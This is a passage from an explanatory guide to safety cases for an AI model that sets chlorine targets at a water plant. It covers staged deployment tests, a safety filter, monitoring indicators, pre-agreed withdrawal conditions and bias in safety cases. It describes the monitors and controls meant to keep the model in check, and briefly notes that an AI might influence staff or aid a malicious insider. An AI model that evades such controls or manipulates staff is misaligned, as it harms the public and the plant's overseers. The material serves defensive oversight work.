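The model gains influence in four stages, and a named person decides after each one whether to go on.

**Simulation.** The team takes 3,000 unrelated moments from several years of plant records and adds faults and difficult notes in realistic proportions. If none of the model's proposals is unsafe, claim 2 holds with 95 percent confidence. At ten seconds per answer, 3,000 cases take a little over eight hours. Simulating 250 consecutive hours would also produce 3,000 proposals, but they would be much weaker evidence because most would have nearly the same inputs as the one before.

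In the hardware test, engineers connect the real controller and filter to a simulated tank. They send the filter 30,000 different unsafe targets, which takes about eight hours at one a second. The filter must stop all of them to support claim 3. The engineers also freeze a flow reading, cut the connection to the model and delay its answers. CISA notes that virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects do not need modelling. Virtual controllers therefore suit the 30,000 targets, but the engineers should test the frozen flow reading on the real hardware because claim 4 covers wiring and power supplies.

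In the advice-only stage, the model works with live data, but an operator has to approve each change. The model makes 96 proposals in an eight-hour shift. If three-quarters of them leave the target unchanged, the operator has 24 to read, which takes about eight minutes at 20 seconds each. The model reaches 3,000 proposals in ten and a half days, but those days may all be dry, so this stage should last until it has been through the spring floods and the high demand of summer. Engineers should also check every proposal afterwards with the second flow meter, because operators reject only the mistakes they notice.

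This stage provides little evidence about the filter. At 105 unsafe proposals a year, the filter would take about 285 years to receive the 30,000 it receives in one night on the test equipment.

At first, the model sets the chlorine target only while an operator is present, and only between 0.95 and 1.2 mg/L. After the correction for fast-moving water, every target in this range is safe at every permitted flow, so a stuck flow meter can't make any of them unsafe. This removes the common cause failure, but the plant uses more chlorine than it needs on quiet days.

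Before widening the range, the owner should ask how much the lower targets would save. Below 0.94 mg/L, safety depends on knowing the flow, and claim 4 becomes critical again. If the saving is small, it may be best to keep the plant at this stage permanently.

A team may also find that the evidence doesn't support the decision it planned to make. The RobotCorp team first planned to deploy the AI throughout the company. They narrowed the plan to coding for product development, added controls, and finally considered whether to pay for more controls and evidence instead of whether to deploy. Similarly, the water plant might limit the model to giving advice for another year and install a second flow meter.

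### Monitoring and withdrawal

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements of whether the safety case still holds in service. For claim 2, the plant can count the proposals that fall below the filter's minimum. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the plant should see about two a week. If they are independent, chance alone would produce seven or more in a week only about once in four years, so seven is a reasonable alarm level.

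This indicator would be misleading if the filter relied on the same stuck meter as the model, because the filter would count no unsafe proposals even when the model made them. The plant therefore needs separate indicators for claim 4, such as the difference between the two flow meters, and regular laboratory samples that do not depend on either meter.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) discusses how to tell whether a set of indicators covers the whole safety case, and proposes further indicators to check the original ones. In the water plant, one of these could count the problems that laboratory staff found before any of the original indicators reacted. If that count rises, something important is missing from the original set.

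The owner should agree on the conditions for withdrawal before the model takes control, while nobody has a reason to explain away bad results. For example:

- If the two flow meters differ by more than 5 percent, the controller switches to the fixed target at once.
- If seven unsafe proposals occur in a week, the model returns to advice only.
- If one unsafe target reaches the controller, the model returns to advice only until investigators find the cause.
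- If the supplier changes the model without notice, the owner disconnects it.

The third condition is reasonable even though the main claim allows up to 10 unsafe targets per million hours. At that rate, the chance of seeing even one in a year is only about 8 percent, so one early failure is a good reason to suspect that the estimate was wrong.

CISA recommends expanding the plant's existing safety and incident procedures to cover the AI's new failure states and ways to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should practise running the plant on the fixed target so that withdrawing the model is routine.

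### Which evidence expires after a change

Any change to the system can invalidate part of the safety case. The table shows what the owner has to repeat.

| Evidence | New model version | New prompt | Change to the plant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests of the model's proposals | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat for all affected conditions |
| Tests of its stated reasoning | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat if the inputs change |
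| Internal analysis | Repeat, with new probes | Check again | Check again |
| Proof of the filter's program | Still valid | Still valid | Valid only if its assumptions still hold |
| Tests for shared faults | Check which sensors the model reads | Check which sensors the model reads | Repeat |
| Field record of the model | Starts again | Starts again | Counts only for unaffected conditions |
| Field record of the filter and sensors | Still counts | Still counts | Counts only for unchanged parts |

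The evidence about the filter stays valid longest, which is another reason to base most of the argument on it. It can still become invalid even if nobody changes the software. If workers build a wall inside the tank that reduces its volume from 300 to 240 cubic metres, the water spends only 24 minutes there at the middle flow, and the proved program calculates the wrong minimum.

A new prompt needs as much testing as a new version of the model. Even a short addition, such as "avoid complaints about taste", might lower every target. The owner should give the prompt a version number and let nobody edit it on the live system. Changing the interval between calls to the model from five minutes to fifteen also requires a new analysis, because the possible deviation grows with that interval in Du and Chan's stability template.

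Because the simulation test takes only one night, the owner can repeat it after every update. Each repeat should include new cases, because the same 3,000 stop being a fair sample if engineers adjust the prompt until the model passes them. The months of advice-only operation are harder to repeat, so the owner may have to skip most updates.

### Confirmation bias and paper safety

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that AI developers who write their own cases may try to show that a system is safe instead of finding out whether it is. For example, they might test for a dangerous ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal it. A water company could do the same by choosing test data from calm weeks.

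A safety case can also become a bureaucratic exercise. The review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, cited by Habli and colleagues, highlighted this danger. Length makes the problem worse, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that safety cases can run to several hundred pages. The paper proposes that language models help review them. The models may well find missing references and contradictions, but if a similar model helped write the case, the reviewer may share its mistakes.

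Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for frontier AI too often justify a finished product. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. They see a similar concern in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues propose assessing risks from the beginning of development until the system is retired.

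The water plant's owner can adopt this remedy only in part, because the model was complete before the owner bought it. The hazard analysis did change the filter, the sensors and the permitted range, so work on the case shaped part of the design instead of only justifying it afterwards. Early risk assessment can shape everything around the model, which is another reason to rely mainly on the surrounding equipment for safety.

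*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that UL 4600 makes the author of a safety case responsible for defining "safe". The water company could raise its limit from 10 unsafe targets per million hours to 200, and a system with the shared flow meter would pass. The health authority or another outside body should therefore approve the limit before the tests begin.

An independent assessor is the most familiar protection against bias. UL 4600 requires one, but according to the unofficial guide, the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Experts within the development team make the detailed technical assessment. For the water plant, an outside assessor who chooses some of the test cases would be a stronger check.

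Teams can also look outside their own field for possible doubts. When the RobotCorp team compared their case with British guidance on employees who misuse their access, they realised they had not considered whether the AI might influence staff or help a malicious person reach systems and data. They had missed both possibilities in an earlier session held to think of defeaters.

It is uncertain whether any of this makes systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, acknowledge critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that they work, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. There is even less evidence for the newer remedies. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who signs the approval should show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They designed tests for these abilities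 but have not yet tried them on anyone.

The water company could run an inexpensive test of the manager's understanding. Before signing, the manager writes down what the chlorine target, the filter and the shut-off will each do if the flow meter sticks at 600. The engineers then freeze the reading at 600 on the test equipment to check those predictions. The shut-off won't close the outlet in this case, so a manager who predicted that it would isn't ready to sign.
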